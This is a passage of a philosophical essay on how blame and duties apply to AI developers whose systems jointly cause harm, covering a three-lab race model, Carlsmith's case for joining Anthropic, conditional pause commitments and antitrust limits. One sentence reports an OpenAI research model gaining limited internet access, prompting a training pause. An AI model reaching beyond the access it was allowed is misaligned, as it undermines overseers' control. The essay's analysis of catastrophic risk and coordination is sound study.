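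Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests starting from the individual acts. Each gunman's shot belongs in the set because it tended to cause the death, which is a fact about that shot and not just the group. In the same way, A's fleet belongs with the other two because its orders helped send drugs to the wrong places.

In the 1988 draft, four years after the book, Parfit wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and credited a paper by Frank Jackson. Jackson had pointed out that two people together can have an alternative that neither has alone. Parfit still allows us to say that the two acted wrongly together, in the sense that they could have produced a better outcome. But he denies that this means the pair is to blame, because "Blame attaches only to individuals", and we should blame individuals according to what they had reason to believe when they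 acted.

Jackson's answer also takes into account what the gunmen had reason to believe. Petersson reports that Jackson defended the view that only the effects of the particular act count, so he accepts something like step 3. But he pointed out that real gunmen could never be completely certain that the other bullet would kill. If they had planned the shooting together, each would also have made a difference by helping to plan it. Jackson is therefore objecting to how confidently people claim that they make no difference.

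In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) gives the same kind of answer with numbers. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th triggers another order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, which is as bad in expectation as causing the suffering of one.

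Developer A is in a similar position when it decides whether to release its fleet. A's decision determines whether harm occurs if exactly one of its two rivals releases. If each rival will release with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance of this is 2*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 90 percent, that chance is 18 percent, so if 200 patients are at risk, A saves 36 lives in expectation by not releasing. At 99 percent, it still saves about four. Even if it later turns out that the patients would have died anyway, A did not have that excuse when it made its decision.

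The answer fails if A is certain that both rivals will release, because the chance that its restraint makes a difference is then zero. Philosophers also dispute how widely the answer works. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues against Kagan's and Parfit's appeals to expected consequences, and Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that some cases involve no trigger and that expected value can't solve all of those that do. Julia Nefsky observes that we can respond to such cases either by showing that the act might make a difference after all or by finding another reason to refrain. Jackson and Kagan take the first approach. A company that was certain would still face an argument like Parfit's of 1984, which doesn't depend on what the company knew about its rivals.

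Parfit argues that people who admit a small difference should not dismiss it without weighing the size of the chance against what is at stake. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million. If many reactors each have many components, and each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will be a catastrophe fairly soon.

### Gan's model of a three-way race

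Each company racing to build more capable AI adds some danger of its own, with no threshold like that of the two fleets. The question is therefore how much of the total danger one company can remove. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to calculate this for three companies, which Gan calls labs.

The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. It chooses what share to use for making its AI more capable, keeps that share fixed, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the AI becomes dangerous.

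A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps some value of its own, and one also wins half of the industry's total value as a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A year's head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Suppose one of three labs considers delaying for another month. Arriving later would lower its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and its reduced chance of winning the prize would lower it by another 2.5 percent. The delay would also reduce the danger, but only by a third as much as if all three labs waited, because it affects only the risk from the lab's own research. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the lab only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least three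 times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If a common rule delays all three, one of them still wins the prize, so the industry loses only the 0.25 percent, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by that much.

Racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they spend 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 5.8 percent risk. Gan then asks what happens if only one lab slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

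| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of each rival | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all three do | One lab's part of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 5.8% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the model, it still cuts the risk of catastrophe substantially, from 75 to 57 percent, and most of that cut doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. Gan's formulas give a risk of about 61 percent if one lab slowed to 0.06 percent and the other two stayed at 50 percent. Step 2 of the excuse would therefore be false in the model even if step 1 were entirely true, because a lab that slows down adds less danger of its own.

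The same formulas show why no lab would do this out of self-interest. The restrained lab's chance of the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent and its expected payoff by about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff would roughly double. Under the common rule, every lab's expected payoff would more than triple.

The White House Accord, which deals with safety controls and audits, doesn't slow this race. It leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so each gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing risk would fall to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan does not estimate whether audits would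 raise safety shares that much. A voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

All of these results rest on scenario assumptions. Gan takes the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes a research share of 50 percent, and sets the prize's sensitivity to speed at whatever value makes racing labs choose that share. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how fast the real companies are racing or how dangerous this is.

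Changing the inputs changes the results a lot. With two labs, the research share is 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent. With four, the labs go as fast as they can and the risk is 81 percent. If arriving early matters half as much for the prize, three labs spend only 8 percent on research and the risk is 49 percent. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. By Gan's formulas, one lab slowing to the coordinated pace would lower it from 25 percent to about 18.5 percent if its rivals didn't react. If the racing risk is below about 12 percent, or the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of the prize's sensitivity makes labs settle on 50 percent, and that version of the model breaks down.

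If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't change their speed. The model leaves out what worries careful developers most, that a less careful lab will take the lead, because it treats all three labs as equally careful and the danger as the same whichever one leads.

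### Whether the rivals have to race

Gan assumes that a lab gains by arriving first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny this in *Against racing to AGI*, at least for nations, their main concern. AGI is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They explain that those who favor racing towards it see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does, so it does better by racing whatever the other does.

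Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers leave out too much. They argue that racing raises the winner's risk of losing control of its AI or provoking a preventive war, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They accept that racing might be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but deny that any opponent is certain to, partly because our own conduct influences what opponents do. If they are right, two racing countries are on one of Parfit's lower peaks, where neither should stop while sure that the other will continue, but both would be better off if both stopped. The argument applies less fully to companies, since a company can profit from a lead without dominating anyone.

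Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing hard at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. Several cities may be hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling horses in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one. Grace notes that people cite the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination, and that both justifications hold only if racing is in the racers' interest.

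The excuse also implies that a company that stops alone will lose its place. OpenAI stopped some of its work alone twice in 2026. On August 18, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and training resumed without a live connection.

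There is little public evidence that rivals slowed down or sped up in response to the pauses. The pauses are also weak evidence about a longer slowdown, because they were short and OpenAI made the second one to deal with a specific failure, not to change the industry's pace. They do show that a leading developer can stop such work for days or weeks without anyone else's agreement.

Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how much a short delay might help. If one lab slowed its research enough to finish two weeks later, its chance of the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to a little under 74.7. Even if a catastrophe killed only a million people, the delay would prevent about 3,500 deaths in expectation. Parfit's engineers would be wrong to ignore small differences of this sort.

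### Taking part to keep a worse rival from leading

A developer may reply that if it held back, the prize would go to someone more reckless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended taking part in AI development in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, when he left a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. His defense is unusual for how much it concedes. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also believes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence with present knowledge.

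He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else might build it anyway. He adds that people can easily abuse this justification, for example when they really want "to be part of the action".

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can study the most advanced models and share the results, demonstrate dangerous behavior, set better standards for the industry and argue credibly for regulation. Against this, he counts Anthropic's contribution to the race and to faster progress. The industry without Anthropic seems worse to him, but he notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would do instead.

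Carlsmith also considers the argument that Anthropic should do what it wants every company to do, and stop. He answers that some of the others say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not follow Anthropic's example. This is a good reply to someone who expects one lab's restraint to spread to the others. But in Gan's model, most of the benefit of one lab's restraint comes even if its rivals do not hold back. Carlsmith's defense therefore has to rest on his judgment that the good Anthropic does by working at the frontier outweighs the danger it adds.

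Parfit has an example in which this kind of reasoning succeeds. A man has drunk poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it, because the man will die anyway and someone else will live. The comparison favors a careful developer, but such a developer has more to establish than Y does. Nothing Y does can affect the poison, whereas a company that joins a race may speed up its rivals. Y also knows that the other person will live, while a careful developer can only predict the good it will do.

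Carlsmith discusses working against the race from outside AI companies, for instance by promoting an international treaty, though one reader objected beneath the essay that he had ignored this obvious option. He supports coordinated limits on AI development, but thinks people should also be learning how to make AI safe. He also isn't convinced that people generally promote limits better from outside, because companies are well placed to help, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. A greater difficulty is that any developer can use his argument to justify staying in the race. Developer A may stay in because it thinks B is careless, while B stays in because it thinks the same of A. They can't both be the more careful one, yet the argument would keep both racing. The argument needs evidence from outside the company, which evaluators with employee-like access might be able to supply.

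Carlsmith accepts that the argument could stop applying. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and devote itself to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on it making commercially crippling sacrifices. These doubts matter because a company that stays for the reason he gives must be willing to leave if it learns that the reason no longer holds, a demand Gardner also made of the arms dealer.

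### What is left to blame

Suppose the race ends in a catastrophe, and C's model causes it. A can truthfully say that C would have built the model anyway. Unless A's speed led C to take risks it would otherwise have avoided, A did not cause the catastrophe, and it would be unfair to blame A as though it had. But A exposed everyone to the danger of its own models for as long as it raced. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for the risk to the children, whether the next car hits one of them or nobody gets hurt.

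If A's own model causes the catastrophe, A can say only that C might have caused one later, which doesn't change who caused the one that happened. The joint harm case lies between these two. A's orders were among the causes of the deaths, but if A had overwhelming evidence that both rivals would release their fleets, its decision to release added almost nothing to the patients' risk. This might reduce A's blame for the deaths, unless Parfit's 1984 view is correct. Without such evidence, A took a real risk that its fleet would make the difference.

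A developer that stays in the race to keep out a more reckless rival may have added no risk overall. If it has good evidence for this and acts for that reason, it does not seem to deserve blame for staying. However, it can usually slow down without stopping. In Gan's scenario, a lab that cut its research share from 50 to 10 percent would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent and, by the same formulas, would still have about a 19 percent chance of the prize. Keeping a reckless rival from leading may require more speed than that, but the developer would have to show how much more. It remains to blame for any risk it adds by going faster than this purpose requires.

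## What each developer owes if the group is not an agent

If the set of developers cannot have obligations or deserve blame, "The developers should have saved the patients" can be true only as a claim about A, B and C individually. But each company is still an agent. It may have to limit the harm its own systems do, and it may also have to help create a group that can do what no company can do alone.

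### Ending one's own contribution

Most people would agree that we should avoid causing harm when we can foresee it and reasonably prevent it. A company that sells purchasing agents to hospitals should therefore find out how they behave alongside its rivals' agents. A can do some of this by itself, by buying access to the agents that B and C already sell and running all three fleets in a simulated marketplace. It needs its rivals' help to test agents they haven't released. Developers have cooperated in a limited way before. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Testing fleets together can't prove that one is safe alongside every other, but a developer that never did so can hardly use surprise as an excuse if patients die. If patients die despite the tests,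 A should still pay for its part of the damage, perhaps in proportion to its share of the agents, as Jubb proposed for factories on a river.

It is less clear whether A's first concern should be limiting its own contribution. Philosophers who write about climate change disagree about the same question. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, examines the view Elizabeth Cripps defended in 2013. Cripps thinks people with no organization or common goal can still be "weakly" collectively responsible for a serious harm, on three conditions. Their acts must together have caused the harm in a way they could have foreseen. Each must have been able to foresee that enough others were in a similar position. Each must also have been able to avoid contributing by making a sacrifice much smaller than the harm. Someone belongs to the responsible set if they contribute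 an amount that would cause harm if everyone contributed that much.

The three developers meet these conditions if they knew about the danger. Suppose the marketplace would be safe if each company ran no more than a thousand agents. A company running eight hundred would then not be among those responsible, even if its agents were placing orders on the day the patients died.

Cripps infers that the members of the set should act together to end the harm. Until they can, each should mainly promote the organization this requires, and only secondarily cut their own emissions. She compares this to a burst dam above a crowded valley. Bystanders could pull people out of the water one at a time, but would save more lives by working together to repair the dam.

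Placani accepts that emitters are responsible in this weak sense but rejects the inference, because emitters are causing climate change, whereas the bystanders didn't break the dam. In a closer analogy, the people on the bank would be tearing pieces off the dam, and the first thing they should do is stop. Placani also imagines ten strangers on a subway train, each holding a strap. Without their knowledge, the straps are slowly tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. When they see what is happening, each should let go, although no single strap makes a noticeable difference. A passenger who held on while urging the others to organize would have misunderstood the problem. There is no group beyond the ten passengers, so it is misleading to treat the harm as something the group does and the passengers merely ought to oppose.

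If all three fleets are already running in the joint harm case, Cripps would have A focus on getting B and C to accept a limit, while Placani would have A withdraw its own fleet first. Withdrawing first seems right, partly because it makes organizing easier. While three fleets are running, no company can save the patients alone. Once A has left, either B or C could end the danger by leaving too, so neither can excuse staying by saying that leaving would be futile. Suppose B and C would each leave with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the other. The chance that the danger ends is then 9 percent if A stays, because both must leave, and 51 percent if A leaves, because one is enough.

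The bystanders at the dam have to choose how to spend their time, but a company can switch off its agents and call its rivals on the same day. Placani agrees that emitters may also have to promote collective action, so the disagreement is about which obligation comes first.

Withdrawal can harm hospitals as well as A. Placani borrows Henry Shue's distinction between luxury emissions and emissions people need for subsistence. A similar distinction applies to purchasing agents. If a hospital relies on an agent to find a scarce drug tonight, A may need to keep it running until a human buyer can take over. A has no such reason to keep running agents that only save a purchasing department some money.

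Acting first is less attractive in the joint omission case, where the danger remains unless all three companies cap their fleets. If B and C would each independently follow A's example with a probability of 30 percent, A's cap has only a 9 percent chance of leading to caps at all three, and A loses business either way. A has more reason to promise a cap on condition that the others adopt one too, so Cripps's emphasis on organizing suits this case better.

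### Holding back until there is a rule

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, defends both a duty to organize and a duty of restraint. She asks which principles people could not reasonably reject, given that some people will break whatever principle we adopt. In the long run, she thinks, people whose acts combine to cause harm should organize, because an institution can divide the burden fairly and settle which of several possible rules everyone should follow. If serious harm is close and organizing would take too long, they should also hold back in the meantime.

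To decide who has to hold back, Kahn imagines three chemicals that are harmless separately but produce a deadly gas when they mix in a lake. Twenty companies or people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third, and the gas kills six people. A rule like Parfit's, which picks out the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, would require only the twenty to stop. If one of them disobeyed, the six would still die. The rule is also unfair to the twenty, who are doing the same kind of thing as the other seventy. Kahn therefore follows Nefsky and asks everyone whose act could be part of the cause to hold back, as long as it is still open whether the harm will occur.

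In the joint harm case, any two of the three developers could prevent the deaths by staying out. But if we asked only two to stay out, one defection would kill the patients, while they would survive one defection if we asked all three. So A can't leave it to B and C to stay out.

Kahn's duty of restraint does not apply when the harm is certain to happen whatever the contributors do. This exception is reasonable in principle, but it gives a company a motive to exaggerate how sure it is that its rivals will go ahead. To rely on the exception, the company would need much better evidence than a belief that some rival always goes ahead.

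### Taking steps toward a group that can act

Restraint alone doesn't produce a common rule. Stephanie Collins proposed in 2013 that when people could do something important only as an organized group, and no such group exists, each has a duty to collectivize, which means taking steps toward forming one. Lawford-Smith adopts this duty as a replacement for the obligations that others assign to unorganized groups.

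Nobody can form a group alone, so each developer's duty is only to take the steps it can take by itself. Lawford-Smith lists several such steps. People should signal that they will cooperate if others do, and try to persuade anyone who is reluctant. Once enough have signaled, someone should start and the rest should respond. In the joint omission case, A could write to B and C offering to cap its fleet if they cap theirs. A could then propose a date if both accept, or ask C why if it refuses and try to persuade it. The duty can also be to join or reform a group that already exists. For example, a signatory of the White House Accord could ask to put pace on the agenda of the Accord's meetings.

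One of three objections Lawford-Smith considers is that this view misses what went wrong. In her example of the twenty witnesses to a fatal beating, it seems feeble to complain only that they failed to signal to one another. She accepts this consequence, but the complaint is less feeble than it sounds. The duty to signal comes from the good that an organized group could do, so neglecting it is worse when more is at stake. A developer that ignores a rival's letter about patients who may die is therefore committing a serious wrong, not just being rude.

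Signaling may also be futile. Forming the first link of a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer is pointless if nobody else will join, and offering to join a chain seems just as pointless if nobody else will offer. Lawford-Smith replies that a person can at least make the offer alone, whereas forming the chain takes several people. Offering also usually involves little effort or risk, and a nod when someone raises an eyebrow can be enough, so a small chance of success is usually sufficient reason to do it. She makes an exception for cases such as a labor camp where the guards shoot anyone who shows a willingness to resist.

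A company risks more by signaling than a person does by nodding, since investors may dislike a promise to slow down. But if the company promises to slow down only if its rivals do, it gives up little unless they make the same sacrifice. The burden is therefore small compared with the lives at stake.

The remaining objection is that willing people may still fail to agree. Several bystanders might all be ready to stop an assault, but none may want to stand nearest the attacker. Lawford-Smith concedes that the duty to collectivize doesn't guarantee success. She thinks it works better where people already have clear aims, known roles and a way of choosing leaders. Adding a duty to be flexible wouldn't solve the problem, because if everyone defers to everyone else, the group still gets nothing done.

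This is a serious difficulty for developers who favor different remedies, but they have more time than bystanders at an assault and can write down their second choices. Developer A might say that it prefers a cap but would accept B's joint tests or C's halt mechanism. If B and C did the same, they could all see whether any one remedy was acceptable to all three.

### Contributors and bystanders

Lawford-Smith and Collins base the duty to collectivize on the good a group could do, so it can apply to anyone well placed to help, such as the marketplace's owner or a cloud provider. Kahn has instead argued that people must organize to prevent harms they would otherwise keep contributing to, though in her 2023 paper she leaves open whether ability or benefit might be a better basis for assigning the duty.

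Her version fits the developers' case because it gives a reason to start with A, B and C, out of the countless agents that didn't prevent the deaths. It also explains why we can ask more of them than of bystanders. A bystander who organizes a rescue is helping with a problem somebody else created, whereas A would be organizing to stop its own fleet from helping to kill people.

Kahn thinks the duty requires people to act responsively, choosing each step in light of what others have done, so no one can list all the steps in advance. Nor should we judge a contributor by whether the group succeeds, because success also depends on the others. She usually has in mind a government or some other body that can enforce its rules, since people comply more readily when they expect others to comply. For A, this would mean working for a legal cap as well as a private agreement. Once a regulator had set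 the cap, A would have to obey it and help make sure the regulator did its job.

But if only contributors have the duty, A might escape it by leaving the marketplace. That would be strange, since A may know more than anyone else about how the fleets behave together.

### Young and structural complicity

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gives a reason why leaving isn't always enough. Her theory describes structural injustice, in which ordinary practices that nobody designed as a whole leave some people open to domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, illustrate it with migrant domestic workers, who numbered more than 11 million in 2013. Their vulnerability has many sources, such as visas that tie them to one employer, inequality between countries, and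 the expectation that women will do the housework. An employer who is kind and pays well still takes part in this system.

Young thinks blame is usually inappropriate here because each person's contribution is tiny and hard to trace, few people intend the injustice, and many have no realistic alternative. She argues instead that everyone who takes part in the practices shares a responsibility to change them, which they can fulfill only by acting with others. Although Young calls this a responsibility, it is an obligation, because it mainly concerns what people should do from now on.

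Aragon and Jaggar admire this theory but find it too vague. They argue that almost everyone has some connection with almost every injustice, and that Young doesn't explain why a connection alone creates an obligation. Because she looks mainly to the future, she also loses track of why the burden falls on particular people. Aragon and Jaggar propose that the relevant connection is structural complicity. People are complicit in this sense when their actions reinforce an unjust structure, whatever they intend, whereas Kutz's complicity requires a participatory intention. Structural complicity compromises people morally and obliges them to work for change, but it doesn't by itself make them blameworthy.

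Two common responses are inadequate on this view. Fair treatment of the workers one deals with leaves the system as it was. Aragon and Jaggar object to cutting ties with the industry because past involvement may have created obligations that outlast it, and because people who avoid hiring such workers may still benefit from their labor.

Hospital patients are arguably in a similar position, because they can't choose how their hospital buys drugs, and the developers profit from the system that puts patients at risk. If so, a developer that tests its own fleet carefully but accepts the industry's custom of testing each fleet alone is like the kind employer. A developer that leaves the marketplace may have helped hospitals get used to buying through agents, and leaving doesn't undo this. It should at least tell the hospitals, the marketplace's owner and its former rivals what it learned.

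But Young's reasons for avoiding blame don't apply to the developers. Two fleets are enough to cause the deaths, purchase records show who ordered what, and each company had warnings and could have stayed out. Young's reasons apply better to a hospital clerk who uses whatever software the hospital has bought. Her theory may therefore add to a developer's duties without reducing what we can blame it for.

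### Promises and conduct that outsiders can check

A company can easily claim to be taking steps toward cooperation. To check the claim, outsiders need something more definite, such as a published commitment that states what the company will do, under what condition, and who decides whether the condition has been met.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead objects that the charter doesn't define such a project or explain what counts as close. OpenAI could therefore easily deny that the condition had been met.

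Anthropic's promise had a clearer trigger, but it didn't depend on what rivals did. The company had said it would halt work on any model that passed a set level of capability unless it was sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That objection doesn't apply to a promise that takes effect only when competitors make the same one.

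In the joint omission case, A could promise to run at most a thousand agents, starting one month after the marketplace's owner confirms that B and C have promised the same. This would turn the readiness that Aas asks for into a commitment that others can rely on. If B and C published the same promise, all three caps would start together, so nobody would have to go first.

Each company would also need to know whether the others were keeping their word. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check this. Felstead describes a more elaborate scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told about the failure and pause similar work. They resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models.

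Sharing incident data matters in the joint harm case because A's records might show only some odd orders, and the pattern might be visible only when they are combined with B's and C's records. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to share information. But Felstead notes that few details are public, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share. They could check more easily if each company published a deadline for reporting incidents and an auditor confirmed that the company had met the deadline.

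The duty also limits lobbying. A company may oppose a proposed rule, since some would be useless or harmful, but it should then publish an alternative that it would accept and that would bind it too. A company that publicly asks for common limits while paying lobbyists to defeat every specific proposal is working against the group it has a duty to help form.

Employees can also send signals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The signatories can't commit their employers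 to anything, but a company can't claim that nobody raised the issue if its chief scientist signed.

### How far antitrust law is an excuse

A developer may reply that it would accept a common cap but that the law forbids rivals to agree on one. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development this way, in which case even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal. A cap on the number of agents in a marketplace might face the same problem.

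Coordination carries a real legal risk. Nine days after the September 2026 statements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a lawsuit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Companies also had little official guidance. In July, the aicentral newsletter's *The "Safety" Cartel* reported that the government had withdrawn its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't yet replaced them. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law was clear enough.

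But antitrust law forbids much less than a developer might claim. Felstead compares several ways of pausing. A company that pauses alone, without any express or implied agreement, runs little legal risk. A contract between rivals to pause together is very risky. Sharing an auditor is also risky if one company's failed test obliges the others to pause, though objective tests by an independent auditor would give the companies a better defense. Companies that pause because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law. So the law doesn't prevent A from withdrawing its fleet, testing it against its rivals' products, admitting evaluators or asking for a legal cap.

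Companies also have considerable freedom to share safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which US antitrust authorities advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause concern. Reports about dangerous interactions between agents seem similar, while release dates and training budgets are closer to what competitors must not coordinate. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

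| Conduct | Does it need an agreement with rivals? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing or slowing one's own systems | No | Low |
| Admitting outside evaluators | No | Low |
| Obeying a cap set by law | No | None |
| Sharing technical reports of incidents | Yes, for a mutual exchange | Usually low |
| Publishing a promise that depends on rivals' promises | Not formally | Uncertain |
| Signing a joint cap | Yes | High |

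The conditional promise is legally uncertain because a plaintiff could argue that three matching promises amount to an agreement. A could probably reduce this risk by promising to follow any cap that a regulator or the marketplace's owner imposes on all three companies. A could then ask for such a cap without negotiating the number with B and C.

If a company does need an agreement, it should try to find out if the agreement would be legal. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. The department also has a process for reviewing proposed collaborations. A developer that never used either has little basis for blaming the law for its inaction, much like a board that blames its investors but never argued to them for a cap.

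Some companies did seek permission. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, and *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also asking for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

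The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement among the leading companies could protect them from newcomers. A company could answer it by requesting only the permission it needs and publishing the safety agreement it wants to sign. If the authorities refused permission, antitrust law would be a good excuse for not signing the agreement, but not for leaving a dangerous fleet on the market.

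### Whether a public call for a slowdown is enough

The heads of leading developers publicly backed a slower pace in September 2026. A public call can signal willingness to cooperate, and Lawford-Smith includes such signaling in the duty to collectivize. The call gave each company some reason to think that the others might be willing too. But a good signal also specifies what the sender will do and when. None of the leaders said how much their company would slow down if the others did the same, so their rivals had no definite offer to accept. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time.

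Some observers suspected commercial motives because Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a target valuation of $2 trillion, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. A company with a selfish motive can still fulfill its duty, just as a bystander can by joining a rescue to impress a friend. But rivals learn less from a signal that the company would have had reason to send anyway.

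Other developers learn more from a signal when sending it requires a sacrifice. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's share sale because of safety concerns, and Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Both are better evidence of sincerity than a social media post, though neither is an offer about the pace of development.

On Kahn's account, a public call is only a first step, because the duty is to keep responding to what others do. If rivals answer favorably, the company should propose terms. If they don't, it should ask again or turn to legislators, as Amodei did in his second essay. A company that called for a slowdown in September but had proposed nothing specific to its rivals or a regulator by the following spring would no longer be doing its duty.

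### What a company can be blamed for

In the joint harm case, we can explain why the developers deserve blame without appealing to a group. If A released its fleet without testing it alongside the others, or kept it running after learning of the danger, we can blame A for that. A's fleet was also a cause of the deaths, so we can blame A for those too, unless it had a good excuse.

In the joint omission case, A's failures may look small compared with the result. It might have ignored a letter from B, concealed an incident or lobbied against a cap. If we can blame A only for these things, Lawford-Smith's view seems to leave something out. Kahn, who credits Collins with the point, mentions that we could fill this gap by holding people responsible for a bad outcome if they failed in duties that would have prevented it had everyone fulfilled them. On this view, if answering one another's letters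 would have led the three companies to adopt a cap, those that didn't answer are to blame for the deaths as well as their silence. This seems fair if they could have foreseen that their silence might lead to deaths.

It also gives a more sensible result than Held's principle does when the companies behave differently. If A made a serious offer and B and C ignored it, then B and C are to blame for the lack of a cap, and A isn't. The boards of B and C can also explain why they ignored the offer, apologize to the families and accept a cap next time.

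Suppose instead that all three companies negotiated honestly, shared their data and listed their second choices, but the patients died before the companies reached an agreement. Nobody would then be to blame for the lack of a common rule. But if the companies knew that the harm was close and that cutting back their fleets might help prevent it, they should have done so while they talked, and six months of sincere negotiation wouldn't excuse a company that kept its fleet at full size. If cutting back would have been useless or would have endangered other patients, and the companies disagreed for good reasons, the families might still have a claim to compensation, but nobody would be to blame for the deaths.
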